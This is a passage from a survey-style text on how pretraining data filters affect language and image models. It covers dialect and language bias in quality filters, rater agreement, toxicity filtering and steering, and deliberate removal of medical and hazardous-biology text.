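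Filters for image data favour English more strongly. Developers of image models collect captioned pictures from the web, and many filter them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into vectors. The filter keeps a picture and its caption if their vectors point in similar directions. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. English would therefore make up about 57% of the filtered set. Languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates.

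OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with English captions, so the filter probably gives a Thai caption a low score because CLIP processes Thai poorly, even if the caption matches the picture perfectly. Because the cause is known, developers can address it. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes translating every caption into English before filtering, so that the original language no longer counts against a pair. Hong and colleagues also found smaller differences between Western and other countries when they looked only at English captions, though some remained.

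### Mentions of identity

A filter can also remove text because of who it is about. The developers of C4 dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces this list to an attempt to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a missing suggestion hardly affects the user. When the list is used to filter training data, it removes whole documents. Because it includes "sex", it removes sound medical advice along with pornography.

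According to Hong and colleagues, the audit found that the list removed more pages that mention minorities, especially those that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people. Hong and colleagues searched for the same identity words in their image captions, setting aside "black" and "white" because these mostly described clothes. They found a similar pattern, although CLIP has no list of forbidden words and was not trained to detect offensive content. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a picture rarely shows anyone's sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it matches the picture less closely.

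They also used software to guess the gender and age of people in about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Before filtering, 42% more faces were labelled male than female, and afterwards 64% more were. They call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group already scarce in the pool loses a larger share of its data. The pattern does not hold for every group. They also grouped the faces by race, using a method based on CLIP's own vectors. The group associated with Black people had the highest pass rate, although it was much smaller than the group associated with white people, and the group associated with Asian people had the lowest.

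Such guesses about a face are often wrong, and Hong and colleagues say that their figures don't prove that identity causes the difference. Pictures of some groups may come more often from websites with careful captions. But whatever the cause, a developer who trains on the filtered set gets the altered mixture.

### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. AAL has its own grammatical rules. For example, a speaker can leave out a form of "to be", as in "he at home", or use "be" to describe a habit, as in "he be driving". The researchers compared AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety found, for example, on Wikipedia.

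They measured how much AAL is in the data developers train on by running a classifier over 12 training corpora, using samples of the largest ones. The classifier estimates which of several demographic groups' language a text most resembles. The table gives the share of documents it labelled as AAL in some of these corpora.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering | 0.18% |
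| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 before the block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama, the first version | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The more heavily filtered corpora tend to have less AAL, but they also come from different web snapshots, so only two comparisons in the table isolate the effect of a filter. One is C4 with and without its block list. The list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) and 37% of those labelled AAL (from 447,032 to 280,604). It also changed the mix of AAL that remained. Every grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues tracked became rarer, and the gap between the most common one, the omission of "to be", and the others shrank considerably. Because these features vary with region and class, Deas and colleagues suspect that the list affects some speakers more than others.

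The other comparison is between FineWeb and its subset FineWeb-Edu. If a filter keeps a fraction *r* of all documents and a fraction *r*_g of a group's documents, the group's share of the corpus changes by a factor of *r*_g / *r*. The AAL share fell from just under 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so a document labelled AAL was about one thirtieth as likely to survive as the average document. Deas and colleagues expected FineWeb-Edu to have little AAL, but the figure still gives an idea of how little informal language reaches a model trained only on educational text.

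Filters can't account for most of the gap between these percentages and the share of people who speak AAL. Even RedPajama-v2 is only 0.18% AAL (±0.09 percentage points). People use AAL more in conversation than on web pages, and the pool contains only online text.

#### How authentic the text is

The classifier was developed on Twitter posts, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or language technology to check documents from C4, collecting 1,054 judgements. The annotators found features of AAL in only 45% of documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in just 23% of those with the highest probabilities, above 0.9. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Some were in a different variety, including a Bible passage in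 Hawaiian Creole. The true shares of AAL could therefore be well below those in the table, unless the classifier also misses a lot of it.

Annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of AAL in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. They thought most of these had no human author at all, and the rest included forum posts with exaggerated slang and companies' social media posts imitating AAL to sell things. In an earlier study, annotators had similar doubts about only 21% of texts that people really had written in AAL. Another 12% or so of the documents labelled AAL in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are authentic in their own way, but they are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or type a question to a chatbot.

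The annotators also considered 29% of the AAL texts in filtered C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the block list. So the list did part of what its makers intended, but it also removed more than a third of the documents labelled AAL.

#### How sixteen filters score it

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and language models prompted to rate quality. They took equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2, each with a probability of at least 0.8 of being in that variety. They measured each score in standard deviations from that filter's average, because the filters use different scales. The AAL documents scored lower on 13 of the 16 filters. Two of the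 three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia.

This is the broadest test of its kind here, but it is weaker evidence than the count of 13 suggests. In C4, the annotators had found AAL features in fewer than a third of the documents with an AAL probability of 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed AAL in the test was something else, and a filter that scores lists of search terms low is working properly. Lists of musicians might also explain the odd result for Wikipedia, since Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier scored pages about music highly. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter, and in Lucy and colleagues' data shorter pages scored lower on nearly every filter. Deas and colleagues compared average scores rather than the shares of documents that pass a real cut-off, so the size of the effect in an actual pipeline is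 unknown.

A second experiment used text of known origin: transcribed conversations with AAL speakers, tweets, and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. These results are encouraging for natural speech, but the experiment included no matching conversations, tweets, or lyrics in mainstream English. A decisive test would compare texts in the two varieties from the same kind of source, of similar length, and with equally useful content.

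### Viewpoints and agreement among raters

None of these audits compared texts that take opposite sides on one question, so they provide little evidence about how filters treat different viewpoints, though some of their results relate to belief. School newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to have higher quality scores, but a county's vote doesn't reliably indicate the opinion in a student's article. In the data of Lucy and colleagues, the Gopher rules removed unusually few pages by self-described atheists, while an English classifier gave unusually high scores to pages by Christians. This may be because both groups write more continuous prose than online shops do.

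Values enter more directly when developers use people's judgements as training data. After pretraining, developers commonly ask raters which of two answers to a question is better, then train the model to produce the preferred kind. Raters may also label single answers as acceptable or harmful. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that these judgements define the "human preferences" that the model learns. They add that the clients and managers who commission the work often decide which values take priority.

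Developers can clean human-labeled data by keeping only items on which most raters agree. Raters sometimes disagree because they are tired or misread the question, and a label that half of them would reverse is a poor example to learn from. But raters also disagree because they have different values, and an agreement score does not distinguish those disagreements from mistakes.

Suppose a fraction *w* of the raters belong to group A and the rest to group B. If a fraction *a* of group A and a fraction *b* of group B accept an answer, the share of the whole panel that accepts it is

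*m* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

and agreement is the larger of *m* and 1 − *m*. The following invented example keeps an item if agreement is at least 80%, and labels it with the majority's opinion.

| Answer | A who accept | B who accept | Panel of 8 A and 2 B | Panel of 4 A and 4 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct recipe | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 accept; kept as acceptable | 8 of 8 accept; kept as acceptable |
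| A threat | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 accept; kept as unacceptable | 0 of 8 accept; kept as unacceptable |
| A joke imitating B's dialect | 100% | 0% | 8 of 10 accept; kept as acceptable | 4 of 8 accept; dropped |
| Advice to let one's parents choose a spouse | 0% | 100% | 2 of 10 accept; kept as unacceptable | 4 of 8 accept; dropped |
| A pun that is hard to follow | 50% | 50% | 5 of 10 accept; dropped | 4 of 8 accept; dropped |

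With the first panel, the joke and the advice stay in the data, labelled with group A's opinion as though nearly everyone shared it. With the balanced panel, both disappear, and the model learns only that recipes are fine and threats are not. Balancing the panel prevents the larger group from overruling the smaller one, but filtering by agreement afterwards removes the questions on which the groups differ. The model will still answer such questions when users ask them, based on whatever else it has learned.

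The joke and the pun both get 50% agreement from the balanced panel, although the joke divides the groups completely and the pun doesn't divide them at all. A developer can tell the two apart by comparing each group's average vote, which requires knowing each rater's group and having enough raters from each. The developer can then also keep the votes themselves as the label, instead of a single verdict.

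Real disagreements don't always follow group lines. Deas and colleagues report how far their three annotators, all native speakers of AAL, agreed with one another. They use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On whether a text had features of AAL, kappa was 0.75, and on whether a native speaker had written it, 0.62. On whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce, kappa fell to 0.19, and on whether it reinforced stereotypes, to −0.02.

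Two raters can agree on many texts even when kappa is near zero. If each calls a quarter of texts stereotyped, at random, they will agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. An agreement filter would then keep most of the texts, even though the raters agreed only by chance. The figures for appropriateness and stereotypes are based on only about 14 texts per pair of annotators, and Deas and colleagues deliberately left both terms undefined to get personal opinions. Their estimate that a quarter of AAL texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes is also weaker because the annotators hardly agreed on which ones did.

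*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites a study of Perspective, a popular program for detecting hate speech, which found that its ratings matched the attitudes of conservative white women among the annotators, who tended to perceive African American dialects as more toxic. If developers train a toxicity filter on judgements like these and use it to clean web text, the filter will remove writing by speakers of a dialect because the raters considered that dialect toxic. In the test by Deas and colleagues, toxicity filters were among those that gave lower scores to documents labelled AAL.

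### From unequal removal to injustice

A difference in removal rates doesn't by itself mean that anyone has suffered a wrong. The usual argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The filter removes more of one group's text than of other text.
2. The removed text was as valuable for training as the text that stayed.
3. Without it, the model serves members of the group worse or portrays them falsely.
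4. Developers could prevent this at an acceptable cost.

The audits support the first premise for particular filters and groups. The evidence is strong for the C4 block list and for CLIP's treatment of non-English captions, but weaker for rural school newspapers.

The second premise is the weakest. Many of the documents labelled AAL were lists of search terms, and many of the removed fashion pages were lists of products. Critics of filtering can answer that no one has shown the removed text to be worse either, except by the disputed score. They have a better answer for language identification, because Chinese names don't make a page of good English less valuable.

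The third premise is about models, so audits of text alone can't establish it. Deas and colleagues didn't train models on corpora with different amounts of AAL. They cite research in which AAL speakers felt that language technology overlooked them, which is consistent with the premise but doesn't show that a filter caused the problem. The pool contains so little AAL that even without any filters, a model would have very little of it to learn from.

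Keeping more of the text could make the portrayal worse. If half the AAL left in C4 seems to AAL speakers to have been written by outsiders or machines, a model trained on more of it may learn a caricature. The block list removed stereotyped texts at a higher rate than other AAL texts, so abandoning it would raise the share of stereotyped texts. Deas and colleagues acknowledge this risk and distinguish understanding a variety from producing it. A speaker of AAL benefits from a chatbot that understands a question in AAL, but may not want it to reply in AAL. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

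This objection weakens the case for loosening filters, but not the complaint itself. Caricature in the training text also harms AAL speakers, and more authentic text would reduce that harm. Most of the filters in the second experiment scored real conversations above tweets and lyrics, so a developer who obtained more transcripts of conversations could probably keep many of those transcripts without changing the filter. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources together with AAL speakers, particularly for models meant for medical or legal use. Doing so takes money and time, and whether that is acceptable, as the fourth premise requires, depends on what the model is for.

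Some critics don't rely on the third premise. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that calling one group's writing high quality expresses a language ideology, a set of beliefs about whose language is correct or valuable. On this view, no collection of text is neutral, and developers should at least state which standard they chose and why. Hong and colleagues likewise treat unequal filtering as a harm in how groups are represented, one that occurs before any model exists. A defender of filtering can reply that the score is only an engineering tool, that the public never sees it, and that a developer may prefer news prose for a particular purpose without looking down on anyone. This reply works better when the filter has a narrow, stated purpose than when the developer presents the resulting model as general-purpose. Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't justify calling resemblance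 to Wikipedia or the news "quality".

Being left out does not always harm the writer. Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather keep their work out of training data, because of copyright or because nobody asked them. Hong and colleagues found very high pass rates for stock photographs and for worksheets that teachers sell online, so being kept can also harm a group's interests. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy. The researchers who gathered the school newspapers used the articles to test the filter but did not train a model on them or publish them, because the writers were minors and had not given consent.

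## When removing text removes a capability

A filter can remove nearly all text of some kind without lowering any of the trained model's scores, and it can lower a score in an area whose text it mostly kept. Measuring a filter's effect on a skill or a piece of knowledge therefore means training at least two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The effect is the difference between their scores.

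### Why an ability can outlast the text

A model may keep a capability after a source is removed, because other sources may contain the same content. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources each time, and compared their answers with those of a model trained on everything. Without biomedical papers, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. Without academic papers, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2%, whereas without Common Crawl pages they fell by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover academic subjects so widely that a model can do without the papers. The choice of test probably contributed too, since many of the "academic" questions come from school science tests, for which physics preprints are poor preparation.

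Text on a filtered topic can also survive in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. They found medical text scattered through FineWeb-Edu in a similar way. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 40% had some but no more than a tenth, and 37% had more than a tenth. A filter that classifies whole documents will keep most of those that mention medicine only in passing.

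Skills carry over between subjects more readily than facts do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology from a training set. The resulting models knew little about the subject, but they answered questions on it well when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, because they had learned to read from other text. A search tool can therefore supply missing facts, as long as someone has published them and the model looks for them.

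Later training can also fill a gap, though not always completely. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then trained each one further on examples of five tasks, such as classifying news articles. A one-year mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, even when the task examples came from the same year as the test. A one-year mismatch between the task examples and the test had a larger effect, lowering scores by 2.8 points.

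### Rare facts and near-complete removal

Suppose *n* documents state a fact and a filter removes each one independently with probability *f*. The fact disappears from the training set with probability *fⁿ*.

| Documents that state the fact | Chance that all disappear, *f* = 90% | Chance that all disappear, *f* = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

A filter that removes 90% of the documents on a subject will usually erase a fact found in two of them, but will almost never erase one found in 50. At a 99% removal rate, it could erase the more common fact too.

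Real filters don't reject each document independently. Documents that state the same fact often share a style and vocabulary, so a filter that rejects one tends to reject the rest. This makes total loss more likely than the table suggests. A model may also need to see a fact several times to learn it, so it could fail to learn the fact even if a few mentions remain. Models are much less likely to lose grammar and basic reasoning, because they can learn these from nearly every document.

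### Toxicity filters and the recognition of toxicity

Developers who remove abusive text want the model to write less of it, but they don't usually want the model to get worse at recognising abuse, which is useful for moderating forums. Longpre and colleagues tested for both effects by filtering a version of C4 made without the block list. One filter removed documents that received a high toxicity score from Perspective, the program for detecting hate speech. Another was a quality classifier that Google had used for earlier models, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books.

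They trained one model on each version. To measure recognition, they trained the models further on labelled examples and averaged the results of four tests. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxic text | Answering other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes documents with a toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
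| Removes documents with a toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Removes the least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Removes more than half of documents for low quality | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% | +0.7% |

The strict toxicity filter halved the model's toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The model also became worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues say this drop in question answering may come from having less training text. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the quality filter removed more text and scores rose.

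A better explanation may be that much of the text Perspective scores as toxic is well written. Documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as average, and text with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores than text with low ones. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and some of the best quality scores. A toxicity filter therefore removes novels that contain swearing along with abusive text. However, this doesn't fully explain the quality filter's results. Removing the highest-quality documents also made models produce more toxic text, and Longpre and colleagues could not explain why.

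The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, one alongside each kind of filter, and on one of the four tests these differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1). The 5.2% fall is more convincing, though it comes mostly from DynaHate, a set of adversarial hate speech examples. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen, another test, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

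### Toxic text and later control

If reading toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it may also make it easier for developers to stop the model from writing any. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points, with two models trained for each mixture.

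Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. At each step of processing, a model represents text as a vector, and concepts such as toxicity seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. There are more concepts than dimensions, so directions have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

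which is 0 when the direction is perpendicular to every other and 1 when it coincides with one of them. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs whatever shares its direction. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of it.

The results from the larger models were consistent with this, but the effect was modest. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, with noticeable gains in a few parts of the model.

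The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal vectors away from toxicity during text generation. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering damaged the model.

| Training text and steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
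|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model under the same steering, and its loss barely rose. Strong steering made it almost harmless on the Toxigen prompts but raised its loss to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 13 for the unsteered C4 model, so its general language ability suffered badly. The benefit of the 4chan data is also less clear on the second set of prompts, where the C4 model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering had similar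 toxicity and loss.

The result also appeared without steering when the models were trained with direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model towards preferred answers. Toxicity on the Toxigen prompts was then 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan. With ordinary training on example answers, the figures hardly differed, at 39.3 and 37.6. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made the models harder to steer again, although they still did better than the model trained on C4 alone.

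Li, Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they say they have definitively answered whether to filter toxic text. They added 4chan text, a concentrated source of abuse, to the fairly clean C4 dataset, whereas a developer who filters the web removes scattered passages from mixed pages. They also held the amount of C4 constant, so the 4chan models trained on up to 28% more tokens. The experiment does show that a model's behaviour straight after pretraining is a poor guide to a filter's drawbacks, because they may appear only when someone tries to control the model.

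### Deliberate removal of a subject

Some developers want a model to lack a capability, and they run experiments to measure how much text they must exclude. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of blocked words, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

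The loss of knowledge was hard to measure. On a public four-way multiple-choice test of biology related to biological threats, the unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but methods that suppress knowledge after training lowered the scores further.

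A failed follow-up experiment gives another reason to be careful with such tests. The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training text, expecting the models to do even worse, but scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

Further training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, and the filtered models withstood over ten times as much training on the removed subject as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues wanted this persistence, but it is a drawback for a developer who removed a capability by accident. Rathi and Radford expect, however, that a developer could add removed text back late in training fairly efficiently.

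Rathi and Radford used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects and filtered it out of FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In some runs they removed whole documents. In others they filtered only the medical tokens within a document, either by hiding them from the model or by letting the model see them without learning to predict them.

The damage can be measured as a slowdown. If a model trained on filtered text needs computing *C* to reach a certain loss on medical papers, and a model trained on unfiltered text needs *C*₀, the slowdown is *C* / *C*₀. For the largest models, it was about 30 when the filter removed documents and over 7,000 when it hid tokens. The slowdown grew with model size because models trained on filtered text improved more slowly at medicine as they grew than models trained on unfiltered text.

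Token filtering interferes directly with the prediction of medical words, so loss may exaggerate its effect. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. On consumers' health questions, another language model judged answers from models trained with token filtering correct far less often than the baseline's, by a factor the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. The filtered models' answers were often fluent, but one attributed botulism in adults to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

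This gap did not make the models harder to control, which seems to contradict the results on toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering others. Those that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The researchers explain this by suggesting that a model can recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Abuse mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it takes experience of how people use them. This explanation would also account for why some of the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects were equally unfamiliar. However, models trained with document filtering learned the refusal task poorly, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is not always easy to control.

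### Leaks and classifier errors

Rathi and Radford's results show how much a few leaks matter. Their token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To imitate a worse one, they flipped a share *r* of its labels at random. A classifier with accuracy *a* then has an error rate of

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *a*)*r*,

so flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases of this kind made the filter much less effective, while a classifier that was already bad did little further harm by getting worse. The timing of exposure had a similar effect. When filtering began only after 40% of training, the slowdown was about a tenth as large.

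A developer can reduce leaks by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it also removes doubtful tokens. Rathi and Radford found that this suppressed medical ability further but raised loss on other text. They argue that, with enough compute, a large model can recover the other abilities from the remaining text. They tested this only on models of up to 521 million parameters, and they warn that the trend with scale might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

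Random flips are also less damaging to filtering than real mistakes in one respect. A real classifier can miss the same kind of passage every time, such as medical advice in slang, so the model still learns a coherent part of the subject.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Both deliberate filters removed a lot of text that was not their target. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. For the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a gentler filter, in which a classifier reviewed the documents with blocked terms. This reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed.

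The models lost much less capability than the amount of text removed might suggest. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent net decline outside biology across 53 MMLU subjects and three tests of common sense and reading. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering caused a slight decline in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities. When they compared filters that raised loss on medical text equally, removing tokens damaged the models' grasp of biology papers less than removing documents did.

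These tests are too broad to rule out narrow losses. A model that could no longer answer questions about treating diseased cattle would score about the same on MMLU. Which subjects count as neighbours also depends on how the researchers define the subject being removed. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They didn't report separate scores for the last three, where the damage might have been greatest.

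### Whether the results apply to quality filters

A developer who uses a quality filter can object that none of this applies to it. Deliberate filters are meant to remove a whole subject, and their makers test the model on that same subject. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocked words from papers collected by the makers of the biology test, and Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their exams. A quality filter responds largely to style and leaves some text on most subjects. If it keeps a tenth of the pages on every subject, a model trained on a fixed number of tokens still trains on as much text about home repair as before, as long as the pool is large enough.

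The quality filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiments partly supports the objection. Its classifier rated biomedical and academic text in the Pile low. Yet when they used it to remove the lowest-rated 9% of C4, performance rose by 6.1% on biomedical questions and 6.4% on academic ones. Performance on questions about books fell by 2.2% with this mild filter and by 6.7% with the strictest, although the classifier favours text that resembles books. Nobody would have predicted either result from the removed text alone. The book result comes from a single dataset, however, and Longpre and colleagues find it puzzling.

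However, the objection assumes that a quality filter always leaves enough text to preserve a capability. The counts by Deas and colleagues imply that FineWeb-Edu kept only about 0.3% of FineWeb's documents labelled as African American Language, if the filter kept the same share of documents as of tokens. A filter designed to remove these documents would probably not remove many more. The toxicity filters select by tone rather than subject, yet the strictest one still weakened an ability that its users might want to keep.

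So the deliberate experiments make a loss plausible where a quality filter removes nearly all text of a kind and other text doesn't teach the same thing. They say little about a subject whose share of the training set merely falls by a third. For that, someone would have to test a quality filter directly. Comparing a filtered with an unfiltered model is not enough, because the filter also removes spam, and the general improvement could hide a specific loss. A better experiment would start from the filtered set and put some rejected documents back:

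effect = score(filtered set + rejected documents of one kind) − score(filtered set + equally many random rejected documents)

For home repair, the first model would get guides that the filter rejected but people judged sound, and the second would get a random selection of rejected pages. Both models would need the same number of training tokens and the same later training. They would have to be tested on questions specifically about home repair, with and without a search tool. The researchers should also repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because the benefit of filtering can change with the amount of compute.

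The test would have to be large. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two models tested on separate questions would have to differ by more than four points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Giving both models the same questions helps, but differences between training runs add more noise, so each version needs several runs. That makes the experiment expensive, but the models could be fairly small, provided they are large enough to answer some of the questions. Rathi and Radford had to use their 1.8-billion-parameter models for the medical exams because the smaller ones did too poorly even when trained on unfiltered data.

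## How strict a filter should be

Developers who filter text by a quality score have to choose a threshold. A higher threshold raises the average score of the remaining text but leaves less text, and fewer kinds of it. The best compromise may depend on how much computing power the developers have, and according to one 2026 study, not filtering at all is best when they have enough.

### What a stricter threshold costs

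A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla after the model that popularised it, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so training would take more than five passes through it, called epochs. A model learns less from a page each time the page is repeated.

A stricter threshold also magnifies small biases in the score. Suppose texts of kind A and kind B are equally valuable, but their scores follow bell curves with averages of 0 for A and −0.5 for B, each with a standard deviation of 1.

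| Threshold | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.7 |

The bias is the same in every row, but under the strictest filter B is only about a quarter as likely as A to be selected. An audit of a filter at a lenient setting can therefore understate what the filter excludes at a strict one.

### Goodhart's law

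Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) applies this idea to quality filters. Across the web as a whole, a page's score may correlate with its quality, but a strict filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages, and some of these have the features that raise the score without being good.

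Gao tested this with GPT-3's random cut-off, which uses the formula (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, where *s* is a document's score from a classifier that recognises pages linked from Reddit. Gao replaced the 9 with six lower values from 1 to 8, and the resulting filters discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Every training set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so a lack of text can't explain the results. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks.

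Some tasks gave scores near chance or too erratic to interpret. On most of the others, accuracy rose as the filter became stricter and then fell. The turning point varied between tasks, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

Gao speculates that the fall in accuracy may be due to regressional Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. But purely random errors would not make accuracy fall. Suppose a page's score is its true value plus an independent error, both following bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 10% of pages have an average score of about 2.5 and an average value of 1.2, while the top 1% average 3.8 and 1.9. On average, half of the score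 is error in both cases, but the stricter filter still selects better pages. Accuracy would fall only if the errors were worse among the highest scores, or if the collection lost something that the value of single pages doesn't capture, such as variety.

A follow-up test by Gao gives some support to the idea that strict filtering lowers accuracy by reducing variety. It used a second classifier to measure how much of each filtered set resembled books rather than pages linked from Reddit. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to drop earlier. Each drop came before accuracy fell on a related task. But part of the result follows from the design, because a filter that selects text resembling pages linked from Reddit will tend to lower any measure that contrasts books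 with such pages. Showing that the missing books caused the fall in accuracy would require putting them back and training again.

Gao warns that the effect may not appear with other classifiers or tasks. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, accuracy with most reference sets kept rising as the filter became stricter.

### Repetition

Gao kept the amount of text constant, but in practice a strict filter often forces developers to repeat the remaining data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this repetition on CLIP-type image models in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. Their pool had 128 million captioned pictures. One filter, modelled on that of the LAION dataset, kept the roughly 10% of pictures that best matched their captions.

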